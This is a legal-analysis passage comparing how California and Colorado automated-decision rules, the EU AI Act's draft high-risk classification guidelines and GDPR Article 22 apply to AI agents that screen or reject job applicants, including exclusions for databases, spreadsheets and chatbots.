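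This difference could matter for agents inside office software. A separate agent that ranks applicants for a recruiter is an automated-decision system. But if the recruiter asks Copilot to rank them in Excel, the employer could argue that it used spreadsheet software that made no decision. A regulator could answer that the exclusion covers the spreadsheet's ordinary functions, not a language model inside it. That answer is sensible, but the condition does not guarantee that it would succeed, because the ranking only facilitates the recruiter's choice.

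The table applies the three tests to an agent that the employer bought separately.

| Test | Agent rejects applicants by itself | Recruiter approves the ranking unread | Recruiter analyzes the ranking and every application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy agency's 2024 draft | Covered | Covered | Covered if the ranking is a key factor |
| Privacy agency's final rule | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
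| Civil Rights Council's rules | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The council's rules give applicants a different protection, against discrimination, so an applicant whom an agent rejects for a foolish but lawful reason gains little from them. DCI Consulting says that employers must tell applicants when they use an automated-decision system, but this duty does not appear in the council's own announcement. An applicant who suspects discrimination can complain to the Civil Rights Department or get a notice that lets her sue. The employer can defend itself with evidence of anti-bias testing, including how good and recent the testing was and what the employer did about the results.

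The council's rules also require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years. DCI Consulting describes this data as any data used in a system or resulting from it, including data about individual applicants and outcomes. For the warehouse employer, that plausibly includes the CV the agent read and the tool call that changed the applicant's status. Those records could help the applicant show that the agent chose "rejected" and that the recruiter never opened her file.

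## How far does Colorado's exclusion list reach when an agent is involved?

Colorado's act covers an agent that rejects job applicants by changing entries in a separate database, because the exclusion list includes databases but not agents. It is harder to say whether the act covers an agent that a supplier builds into the database. An employer could argue that the product is still excluded as a database, since Colorado put a condition on only one of its fourteen items, spreadsheets. In California, every item on the list loses its exclusion when it replaces a human decision.

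### The definition and the fourteen technologies

The Colorado General Assembly defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. This is much wider than California's definition because software qualifies even if it only assists a decision.

The definition of decision-making technology is wide enough to include an ordinary database. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft the attorney general's office published in August, defines processing to include storing, disclosing and modifying personal data. A database does all three, and the record it returns is information that can assist a recruiter's decision. Without an exclusion, a company might have to ask whether its database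 was decision-making technology whenever someone looked up a file.

The act excludes fourteen technologies:

- databases and data storage
- web hosting, web caching, domain registration, website loading and networking
- firewalls, anti-virus, anti-malware, and filters for spam and robocalls
- calculators, spell-checking and spreadsheets.

Spreadsheets are the only tools on Colorado's list that must meet a condition to be excluded. They must require human analysis and must not use machine learning, foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) or large language models. A spreadsheet formula that rejects applicants without human analysis fails this condition even if it involves no AI. Copilot in Excel also fails, even if a recruiter studies the result, because it uses a language model. Colorado therefore clearly answers a question that California's Civil Rights Council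 left open.

The other thirteen items on Colorado's list are unconditional. A landlord who uses only a calculator to reject applicants therefore has no duties under Colorado's act, though a literal reading of California's rule might cover that landlord.

### Is a database with an agent inside still a database?

This question arises for products such as Oracle's, where the agent runs inside the database. Read narrowly, "databases" means technology for storing and retrieving data, so the built-in agent still counts as ADMT. Read broadly, it means any product people call a database, including whatever the supplier has added.

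The wording gives the broad reading some support. The legislature excluded "databases" without a condition but excluded spreadsheets only if they contain no language model, and courts often presume that such a difference is intentional. The legislature also dropped a condition that the repealed 2024 act had applied to every listed technology. Ordinary usage supports the broad reading too, since Oracle calls its product a database and its customers presumably do the same.

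But the act excludes "technologies", and one product can contain several. A language model and a storage system remain different technologies even when one license covers both. The act's definition of a developer is consistent with this, since it includes some companies that make only a component of a covered system. The spreadsheet comparison shows that a database never loses its exclusion, but not how much of a product counts as the database.

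Colorado's exclusion still has a purpose on the narrow reading, because an ordinary database would otherwise meet the definition of ADMT. A company would have some basis for arguing that the narrow reading makes the exclusions in the federal bills and California's rule pointless, since those exclusions remove almost nothing from the main definition.

The narrow reading also fits the purpose of the act better. Under the broad reading, an employer whose language model rejected applicants from inside a spreadsheet would owe them notices but could avoid that duty by moving the same model into a database, which is hard to justify. The legislature also wrote in the disclosure provision that consumers should receive "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions".

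The legislature wanted companies to do less under the 2026 act than under its predecessor, but that doesn't show it wanted to exempt an AI agent because of where it runs. Someone defending the broad reading could cite Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, a law firm's summary that describes the new framework as "decidedly narrower". But the firm's examples are duties that the legislature dropped, such as impact assessments and risk-management programs.

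The narrow reading is therefore better, although the missing condition gives an employer a serious argument. The table shows where the choice matters.

| What rejects the applicant | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent that writes to a database | Covered | Covered |
| Agent built into a database | Covered | Not covered |
| Copilot in a spreadsheet | Covered | Covered |
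| Rule that a person wrote in the database | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The last row is a problem even for the narrow reading. Databases have long been able to run simple rules when a record changes, and an employer could write one that rejects every applicant with less than two years' experience. Running such a rule is an ordinary database function, so the exclusion probably applies, even though the rule rejects people without anyone reviewing their applications. A regulator could argue that the rule is separate decision software that happens to run in the database.

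It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers search. Some databases can find the records closest in meaning to a piece of text, so an employer can ask for the 20 CVs most like its job advertisement. The database is retrieving records, but a machine-learning model determines which applicants resemble the advertisement. The narrow reading depends on separating storage and retrieval from judgment, and this feature combines retrieval and judgment in one step.

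### How the list changed before it became law

The spreadsheet condition was ambiguous in an earlier draft. *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's March proposal behind the bill, put the whole list in one sentence. The list ended with "databases, and spreadsheets that require human analysis", and the same limits on machine learning and language models followed.

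That condition could apply to spreadsheets alone, to databases as well, or to everything on the list. The last reading would have made it a general condition, but it makes little sense for items such as domain registration, which nobody expects to "require human analysis". Another provision in the same draft mentioned spreadsheets by themselves, with nearly the same condition. The work group therefore probably meant spreadsheets alone.

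The bill that the Colorado General Assembly introduced on 1 May listed each technology on its own line, in roughly alphabetical order, and put the condition on the line for spreadsheets. This made it grammatically clear that the condition applies only to spreadsheets. The drafter may have deliberately left databases unconditional, or may just have been tidying up a long sentence.

The legislative record does little to clarify how far the exclusions reach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026), which covers the Senate committee hearing on 5 May, lists the witnesses and reports that the majority leader explained two amendments. It records no discussion of the exclusions, but it is too brief to show that nobody raised them.

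The exclusions and the test for material influence are the same in the introduced bill, the version with the Senate's amendments of 6 May, and the signed act. According to the Colorado General Assembly, legislators adopted six amendments and passed the final bill on 12 May, eleven days after its introduction.

This history weakens the claim that legislators carefully decided to treat databases more generously than spreadsheets. The claim is still arguable, because courts usually start with the enacted text, which puts the condition only on spreadsheets.

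### Tools that only summarize, draft or route

The act also excludes a tool if an individual uses it "solely" for drafting, translating, summarizing, organizing, routing or presenting information. The information must be for "human review of administrative processing". That phrase is awkward and could be a slip for "human review *or* administrative processing". With "or", the exclusion could cover an agent that routes files without anyone looking at them. But the March draft and every later version of the list have "of", so an employer would struggle to persuade a court to change the word.

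This exclusion depends on how someone uses a tool, regardless of what else the tool can do. A general-purpose agent that can reject applicants can still qualify for it while a recruiter uses the agent only to summarize CVs. Once the agent also sets each applicant's status, the recruiter is no longer using it "solely" to summarize.

The words "by an individual", which were not in the March draft, could matter when one agent calls another. If a screening agent calls a second agent to summarize a CV, no individual is directly using the second agent. The employer might argue that the recruiter who started the process is using both. The applicant is protected either way, because the screening agent that rejects her is itself ADMT.

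A summary can also determine the outcome. Suppose an agent reduces each CV to three lines and leaves out one applicant's forklift license. The recruiter reads only the summaries and rejects her for not having the license. The act's duties depend on the influence of "an ADMT output", and an excluded tool is not ADMT. If the agent only summarized the CVs, the employer owes her no notice, even though the summary led to her rejection.

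It is less clear whether sorting is excluded. An employer could say that an agent merely "organizes" applications when it puts them in folders labeled "meets requirements" and "does not meet requirements", but those labels classify people. Under another provision of the act, using ADMT to summarize or organize information does not count as a consequential decision if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification or other inference that materially influences the result. If the two provisions are read together, sorting people by merit should not count as organizing information. The employer could respond, as in the argument about databases, that the exclusion for tools lacks this condition.

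SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, asked the attorney general to recognize that automated "out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. The request is reasonable for people whose cases a reviewer considers, but it would be much less reasonable for an agent that sends 20 applications to a recruiter and leaves the other 180 unread.

### Chatbots whose policy forbids consequential decisions

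Another exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to provide information, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. To qualify, the technology must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision. It must also be subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its content in such a decision.

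The exclusion for conversational tools describes a chatbot better than an agent. A program whose job is to update applicants' records has a different purpose, even if it converses well. A general-purpose assistant that both answers questions and acts could fit the description in some uses.

Suppose a recruiter ignores the policy by pasting 50 CVs into a general chatbot, asking which applicants to reject, and following its advice. The second condition is still met, because the act requires a policy that prohibits this use but does not require anyone to obey or enforce it. If the policy were the only condition, a supplier could keep its chatbot outside the act by writing one, even if no customer read it.

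The other condition probably prevents this. The recruiter is "a person", and she intended to use the chatbot in a consequential decision. If she saved instructions for judging applicants, she arguably configured it for that purpose. On this reading, the chatbot is ADMT when she uses it this way, and her employer owes the applicants notice.

The employer could reply that contracting, advertising and marketing are mostly things suppliers do, so "intended" should refer to the supplier's intention too. But the March draft did not say whose intention mattered, and the bill added "by a person". If legislators had meant only the supplier, they could have written "by the developer", since they used "developer" throughout the act.

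Suppliers do not need the employer's interpretation to protect themselves. A separate provision limits a developer's disclosure duties to uses for which the software was marketed, configured, sold, licensed or contracted. The provisions on discrimination claims also preserve an employer's liability when it uses ADMT in a way the developer did not intend. Legislators evidently expected some customers to misuse these products. The better answer is that a supplier that genuinely prohibits a use has few duties, while an employer that ignores the prohibition has the usual ones. No court has tested this, and an applicant is unlikely to discover that a recruiter consulted a chatbot.

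### Decisions that include actions

Most of the act's duties apply only if automated decision-making technology (ADMT) materially influences a consequential decision. Consequential decisions include any "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer that relates to her access to, or selection for, something on the list of covered subjects. They also include prices and other terms that are likely to seriously limit her access.

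The word "action" matters for agents because, without it, an employer could argue that nobody decided anything about the warehouse applicant and that the agent only updated a record. Setting her status to "rejected" is plainly an action relating to her selection for a job.

The definition of ADMT requires output that helps with a "decision, judgment, or determination" and does not contain the same word. An employer could argue that its agent acts without helping anyone decide, but this would fail in the warehouse example, because the agent had to determine that the applicant did not meet the requirements before it chose the value. The argument is stronger when an action involves no assessment of the person. If an employer tells an agent to delete every application older than 90 days, the agent ends some applicants' chances of getting a job, but it has arguably judged only the date on a file.

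The act then lists activities that do not count as consequential decisions, including routine scheduling, administrative routing, customer service triage, communication of decisions and workflow management. These activities are excluded only if they don't materially influence matters such as eligibility, selection or pay, so an employer can't avoid the definition just by calling its agent a workflow tool. The exclusion for communicating decisions fits the mail system in the warehouse example, which delivers a rejection but does not influence the decision. The exclusions for cybersecurity and fraud prevention are wider and do not have the limit on material influence.

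This list includes spreadsheets requiring "manual human analysis" among the things that are not consequential decisions, which looks like a mistake because a spreadsheet is not a decision at all. The March draft had the same item, and it seems to have stayed in even though the act already excludes these spreadsheets from ADMT.

### When does an agent materially influence a decision?

Under the test, the ADMT output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome. Affecting the outcome can include constraining the decision or ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying the people involved. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

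An agent that rejects an applicant by itself easily meets both parts. An agent that types "rejected" because a recruiter told it to is doing clerical work. An agent that recommends rejections to a recruiter is harder to classify, and here Colorado covers more than California does. In an example from the August draft, software recommends which employees to promote and two people review its recommendations. The employer must still send a disclosure to an employee who is turned down. In California, a thorough review by either person could take the software outside the rule.

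The attorney general has proposed a presumption to make the test easier to apply. It would apply if a recruiter looks at a ranked list and hires from the top, according to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, guidance from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. The firm expects the presumption to cover most résumé-ranking software and most screening tools in applicant-tracking systems.

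A revised draft followed on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026) responded for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. By his account, the draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision when the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome. The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that it consistently applied a hard cut-off or that someone independently reviewed substantial information, or by using other evidence from the time of the decision.

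Crenshaw objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software for her own reasons. He is right that agreement is weak evidence of influence. If an agent and a careful recruiter both check for a forklift license, they will usually agree even if neither influences the other. Crenshaw also argues that the rule would discourage companies from using human reviewers.

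But someone has to produce evidence of how the recruiter decided, and the employer can do that much more easily than the applicant. The employer has the agent's logs, which may show whether the recruiter opened the CV before or after she saw the ranking. If the review was real, the employer should have little trouble rebutting the presumption with such records. The rule would mainly hurt employers that kept no records of their reviews.

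The rules must also define how small a factor has to be to count as trivial. The department proposed two standards, and the October draft adopted the second, which the Chamber supports and SIFMA had also preferred, with some strengthening. Crenshaw describes a test that asks whether the output plays a "significantly larger role" and considers factors such as the reviewer's authority, understanding of the subject and independent review of the information. These factors resemble California's requirements for human involvement. If they survive in the final rules, a ranking agent might also fall outside Colorado's act when a recruiter carefully reads every application, and the two states would be closer than their statutory language suggests.

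The treatment of cut-offs could matter just as much. The August draft gives the example of a homebuyer who is denied a grant because software found that her income was above the program's $75,000 limit. The organization still had to send a disclosure, even though an employee reviewed the result. Crenshaw wants the department to confirm that tools applying criteria set by people are not covered, because they "exercise no discretion of their own".

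When an employer tells an agent to reject everyone without two years of warehouse experience, a person has chosen the cut-off, but the agent still has to decide whether eighteen months in a stockroom and a summer at a loading dock are enough. A program that only compares two numbers makes no such judgment. An exemption for cut-offs should therefore cover only tools that apply them to settled facts.

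### The attorney general's rules and the xAI lawsuit

The August draft defines ADMT only by referring to the act and does not say what counts as a database. The list excluding ordinary infrastructure is in the act itself, although the law firm Seyfarth attributes the exclusion to the proposed rules. The attorney general can therefore interpret the list but cannot repeal it. The act lets him issue rules to clarify any of its provisions, so he could give an example of a database with a built-in agent.

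One example in the August draft suggests how his office might approach the question. In it, a company that builds an AI application on other suppliers' language models must try to obtain the developers' documents for any ADMT among the application's components. The office looked at the parts inside the product, as the narrow reading would require, but the example does not involve an excluded technology.

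The same draft would make language-model agents harder to use for covered decisions. An employer would violate the disclosure requirement if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons why the software influenced an adverse decision. As with California's test for human reviewers, this requirement is harder to meet with an agent than with a scoring formula, and the explanation an agent generates may be wrong.

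The rules were still a draft at the public hearing on 26 October. On the official rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the Colorado Attorney General had promised a revised draft by 23 September, but it appeared about two weeks later. The privacy group EPIC testified at the hearing and joined two other organizations in asking for stronger rules. Business groups wanted changes and more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

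The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The department kept the 1 January 2027 date and said the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. As Crenshaw points out, this statement does not bind the attorney general.

The act takes effect on that date whether or not the attorney general has finished the required rules. Davis Polk writes that it does so "provided" he finishes them, but the act contains no such condition. It requires him to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January. If the rules were late, companies would have to comply without them.

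Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 act in April 2026 and that enforcement is suspended. xAI sued before the legislature replaced that act, so it is uncertain whether the suspension would protect a company that violates the new one. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, still gave 1 January as the compliance deadline.

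## How does EU law classify an agent built from exempt parts?

The EU's AI Act has no general list of excluded infrastructure. Most of its duties on AI systems apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include those that suppliers intend for screening job applicants. An agent that combines several minor hiring tasks can be high-risk if together they influence who gets the job, even if each task would be exempt by itself. The European Commission takes this position in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May.

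### Why an ordinary database falls outside the Act

The Act covers only AI systems, which must infer how to generate their outputs. The European Commission points out that not all software or automated decision-making systems meet this definition. An ordinary database does not make such inferences, but the warehouse employer's agent does when it works out from a CV whether to reject the applicant.

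EU law avoids the argument over product names that arises under Colorado law. If a supplier builds an agent into a database, as Oracle does, the product contains software that infers, and it doesn't matter that customers call it a database.

But the AI Act's definition also leaves out some software that the state laws cover. According to the Act's preamble, a system that only follows rules written by people is not an AI system. A spreadsheet formula that rejects every applicant with less than two years' experience can therefore be decision-making technology in California and Colorado but fall outside the AI Act.

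An AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and essential services such as credit and public benefits. It has a few narrow exceptions, such as one for detecting financial fraud. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk under a separate rule.

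The employment entry includes analyzing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission interprets this broadly in its draft. A system evaluates candidates if it scores, ranks or otherwise assesses them in a way that appreciably influences the process, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The Commission also considers what a decision does to a worker, whatever the employer calls it. For example, permanently suspending a platform worker's account can count as ending the work relationship.

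The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses such a system for hiring must tell applicants about it, and a rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision.

### The supplier's description sets the purpose

The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider must assess the intended purpose before putting the system on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. National authorities can check the assessment. The Act treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the intended purpose.

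Under the AI Act, an agent's classification depends mainly on what its supplier offered it for, and little on its design. Nannini and colleagues compare an agent that screens CVs with one that summarizes meeting notes. Both can use the same language model and the same method of calling tools, but only the CV agent is high-risk. Under the state laws, by contrast, classification depends on how an employer uses the software's output.

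### Four exemptions and the bar on profiling

Article 6(3) exempts a system intended for a listed use from high-risk classification if it performs one of four kinds of task that normally have no material influence on a decision. The examples here come from the European Commission.

| Exempt task | Example that qualifies | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labeling documents "useful" or "less useful" to the assessor |
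| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | Replacing the person's conclusion with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's past grading | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new grade |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving a benefits official references to the relevant law | Recommending a result in a particular case |

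Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. An authority that disagrees can order changes and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The European Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

In hiring, the draft would exempt tools that schedule interviews, acknowledge applications by email, check professional credentials against an official register, or extract information from CVs and organize it in a database for recruiters to search. However, a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, searches a CV database and generates a shortlist is high-risk.

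The two database examples are hard to distinguish, because a recruiter who searches the exempt database for everyone with a forklift license also gets a short list of applicants. The difference is presumably that she chose an exact filter, whereas the other tool assesses which profiles match. A database that finds the CVs most similar to a job advertisement, a hard case under Colorado's list, looks more like the high-risk tool.

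A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as work performance, reliability or behavior. According to the European Commission, simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. But the warehouse agent uses each applicant's CV to evaluate her suitability, so it would be hard to exempt even if its provider described its work as procedural.

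BSA, a trade association for business software companies, asked for a looser rule in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026). It wants the exemption for procedural tasks to cover a system that checks whether applicants have the required experience, provided that a recruiter set the criteria and reviews the results. As with Colorado's cut-offs, this is reasonable only for checks on settled facts. An agent that must judge what counts as experience is evaluating the applicant. If that amounts to profiling, the guidelines cannot exempt the agent, because the Act itself rules out exemptions for profiling.

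### Paragraph 12 and agents sold for any task

Suppliers often sell agents for a wide range of office work without mentioning hiring. Paragraph 12 of the draft covers these products. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does "not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

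Under the draft guidelines, banning a use in the terms of service does not keep an agent out of the high-risk category if the provider's other materials promote that use. For example, an agent is high-risk if the provider's terms prohibit hiring decisions but the provider's website shows the agent ranking CVs. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that generic contractual exclusions will not be enough.

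Colorado's exclusion for conversational tools also depends partly on marketing, but a developer in Colorado has few duties for a use it never offered. By contrast, the EU draft could make a general-purpose agent high-risk from the day it goes on sale because its supplier didn't rule out using it for hiring.

Paragraph 12 could therefore cover most general assistants, since suppliers usually advertise how many things they can do. BSA argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the paragraph replaces the intended-purpose test with a capability test. It says no provider of a general-purpose system can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) says in its consultation response, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026),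 that the paragraph makes an intended purpose hard to distinguish from foreseeable misuse.

BSA overstates what the draft requires. A provider must describe its system's limits clearly and consistently, but the draft does not say the provider must make every excluded use impossible. A provider that rules out hiring in all its documents and never promotes its agent for that use has a good argument that the agent is not high-risk.

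The objection about foreseeable misuse is stronger. Under the Act, the provider's intention determines the purpose, and a use can be foreseeable without being intended. Paragraph 12 is easiest to defend when a supplier advertises an agent for "any office task", since that includes screening applicants, and harder to defend when the supplier describes several ordinary uses without mentioning hiring.

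BSA's alternative would keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk class if the provider clearly presents it as not designed for specific high-risk uses. Responsibility would then pass to the company that chose such a use. A small employer could have to document and test a language model it cannot inspect, while the supplier that profits from the agent's versatility avoids those duties.

If the Commission keeps paragraph 12, many suppliers will probably respond by excluding high-risk uses. Before the draft appeared, Nannini and colleagues described a similar choice for makers of general-purpose agent platforms, who could either restrict uses through contracts and technical limits or build to the strictest standard that any foreseeable use would require. An agent with no restrictions on its use might have to meet the requirements for hiring, exams, credit and asylum cases, so excluding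 those uses would usually be much cheaper. The exclusions would help job applicants only if employers respected them.

### Human approval does not change the classification

California's privacy rule does not cover an agent that ranks applicants if a recruiter properly analyzes the ranking and every application, but the same agent would still be high-risk in the EU. The European Commission reasons in paragraph 70 that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, so it would be odd if that oversight removed the systems from the high-risk class.

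An employer's permission settings therefore do not affect the classification. An agent intended to screen applicants is high-risk whether or not it needs approval to reject them.

Human involvement can still help a provider show that an exemption applies. If a recruiter does all the assessing and the software only converts CVs to a standard format, that supports the claim that the software's task is preparatory. But if an agent recommends rejections, adding an "approve" button does not make its recommendations preparatory.

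DIHK wants the Commission to exclude most decision-support tools that remain under meaningful human oversight, and to consider a system's autonomy. By contrast, CDT Europe, a digital rights group, wants the guidelines to put more emphasis on people's tendency to rely too heavily on AI, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

The Commission's reading of the Act is better, because the employment entry covers systems intended to filter applications, whoever makes the final decision. It also avoids the problem with California's approach, which lets a company judge whether its own recruiters review carefully enough. The disadvantage is that an employer with careful recruiters gets no lighter classification than one that approves everything unread.

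### When exempt parts become one system

Suppose a supplier combines three AI tools. The first copies each applicant's forklift license details from their CV into a database. The second checks the license against an official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The third schedules interviews. Each could qualify for an exemption if the supplier sold it separately for that task.

The supplier then connects them so that applicants marked "confirmed" get an interview and the others get a rejection. None of the tools scores or ranks anyone, but together they filter applications. Unlike the exempt version, the connected license checker also no longer sends problems to a person for follow-up.

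Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission treats several AI systems as a single system if they have a combined purpose or joint outputs that "materially influence an individual decision". The Commission wants to stop suppliers from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. The paragraph expressly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The three connected tools would therefore be high-risk.

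The result is different when an agent uses a database that contains no AI. In the warehouse example, the agent is high-risk on its own because its purpose is to screen applicants. The database may appear in the technical documents for the whole product, but carrying out the agent's instruction does not make it an AI system.

Two cooperating agents are harder to classify. Suppose one agent summarizes each CV, and another reads the summaries and rejects applicants. Colorado law may exclude the agent that only summarizes. Under the EU draft, the two agents form one system if they work together to screen applicants, because the assessment relies on the summaries.

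Paragraph 76 allows a "genuinely separable" procedural part to keep its exemption if it does not organize or supply information in a way that materially influences the case. An agent that emails interview times after a recruiter has chosen the candidates should qualify. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls this a limited carve-out.

BSA objects that the maker of a low-risk tool could become responsible for a high-risk system because a customer connected the tool to something else. Paragraph 75 classifies the combination without naming its provider, so the company that assembled the parts could be responsible instead. But under paragraph 90, an otherwise exempt part is itself high-risk once it belongs to such a combination, which gives BSA's concern a basis in the text. The Commission could resolve this by saying that the company that creates the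 combination takes on the provider's duties.

The boundaries of a combined system are also unclear. DIHK says companies increasingly use agents from different vendors alongside open-source components and rule-based tools. It calls "material influence" a vague test for deciding which of these form a single system. It also worries that if one part profiles people, every part could become high-risk.

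These are fair criticisms, but a rule that assessed each part separately would be easy to avoid. A supplier could put the summarizing, checking and scheduling in separate agents and claim that none of them made a hiring decision.

### A purpose fixed before the task exists

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes an AI system has clear boundaries when it reaches the market and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Both assumptions hold less well for an agent, because its user can give it a new task at any time.

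Suppose an employer buys a general-purpose agent to process invoices. The supplier's documents consistently exclude hiring, so the agent is not high-risk. A recruiter later tells it to review job applications and reject anyone who does not meet the requirements. Nobody has changed the software or its marketing, but the agent is now doing work on the high-risk list.

Under the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can become subject to the provider's duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that a user's high-risk use may have this effect. BSA goes further and says that any use of a general-purpose system for a high-risk task changes its purpose.

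It is unclear whether one typed instruction changes a product's "intended purpose", especially if the recruiter acted without her employer's knowledge. CDT Europe has asked for guidance on when a company that deploys a system takes on the provider's duties, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the subject. Timing is also a problem, because a provider must finish its assessment and testing before the system goes into service, but the agent can start rejecting applicants seconds after the recruiter's instruction.

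The supplier can also anticipate more than the objection implies. Nannini and colleagues recommend that a provider first list the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A supplier that offers a ready-made connector to an applicant-tracking system can hardly claim that it did not foresee use in hiring. A supplier of a general database connector has much less reason to foresee that use, because the records could concern invoices or applicants.

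Fixing the purpose in advance makes the provider test a system before anyone loses a job or a loan because of it. A law that waited to see what each agent did would often apply too late. DIHK accepts the concept but says that companies cannot define every future use, and it asks for templates and worked examples.

The intended-purpose test therefore works reasonably well for an agent sold to recruiters but poorly for one that takes any instruction. The draft addresses this by treating a general-purpose agent as having a very wide purpose unless its supplier narrows it. The supplier then has to address hiring before the sale, but a recruiter may still not read the exclusion.

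### The draft's status and the new dates

The Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). BSA was still asking for changes in September, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. The Commission planned to do so by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy.

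The final guidelines will not bind the courts, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Freshfields expects the guidelines to shape how regulators and companies approach classification.

The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules. Those for Annex III uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

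The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, and BSA wants it moved to December 2027 to match the new timetable.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

If an agent rejects an applicant before December 2027, the applicant can still rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

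Article 22 of the GDPR can apply whether or not the software is AI, and whatever its supplier intended. It can therefore cover an agent that was bought to process invoices but later rejects job applicants. It can also cover a simple database rule that rejects everyone with less than two years' experience, even though such a rule falls outside the AI Act.

A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

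In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person approve each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had calculated the likelihood that a loan applicant would repay and sent the score to a lender, which refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

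The Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

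The same reasoning applies when two companies use agents. Suppose a recruitment supplier's agent rates applicants and sends the ratings to an employer, whose recruiter almost always follows them. The rating may be the decision under Article 22, and the supplier cannot avoid responsibility by calling the rating preparatory. The result should be the same if the employer's agent reads the rating and sends the rejection.

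SCHUFA is less directly relevant when the same employer runs the agent and makes the decision. No outside company holds information that the employer lacks, so the gap that concerned the Court is smaller. Whether the recruiter's review is genuine then matters more. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities says that a company cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. California's test is similar but also specifies what the reviewer must analyze.

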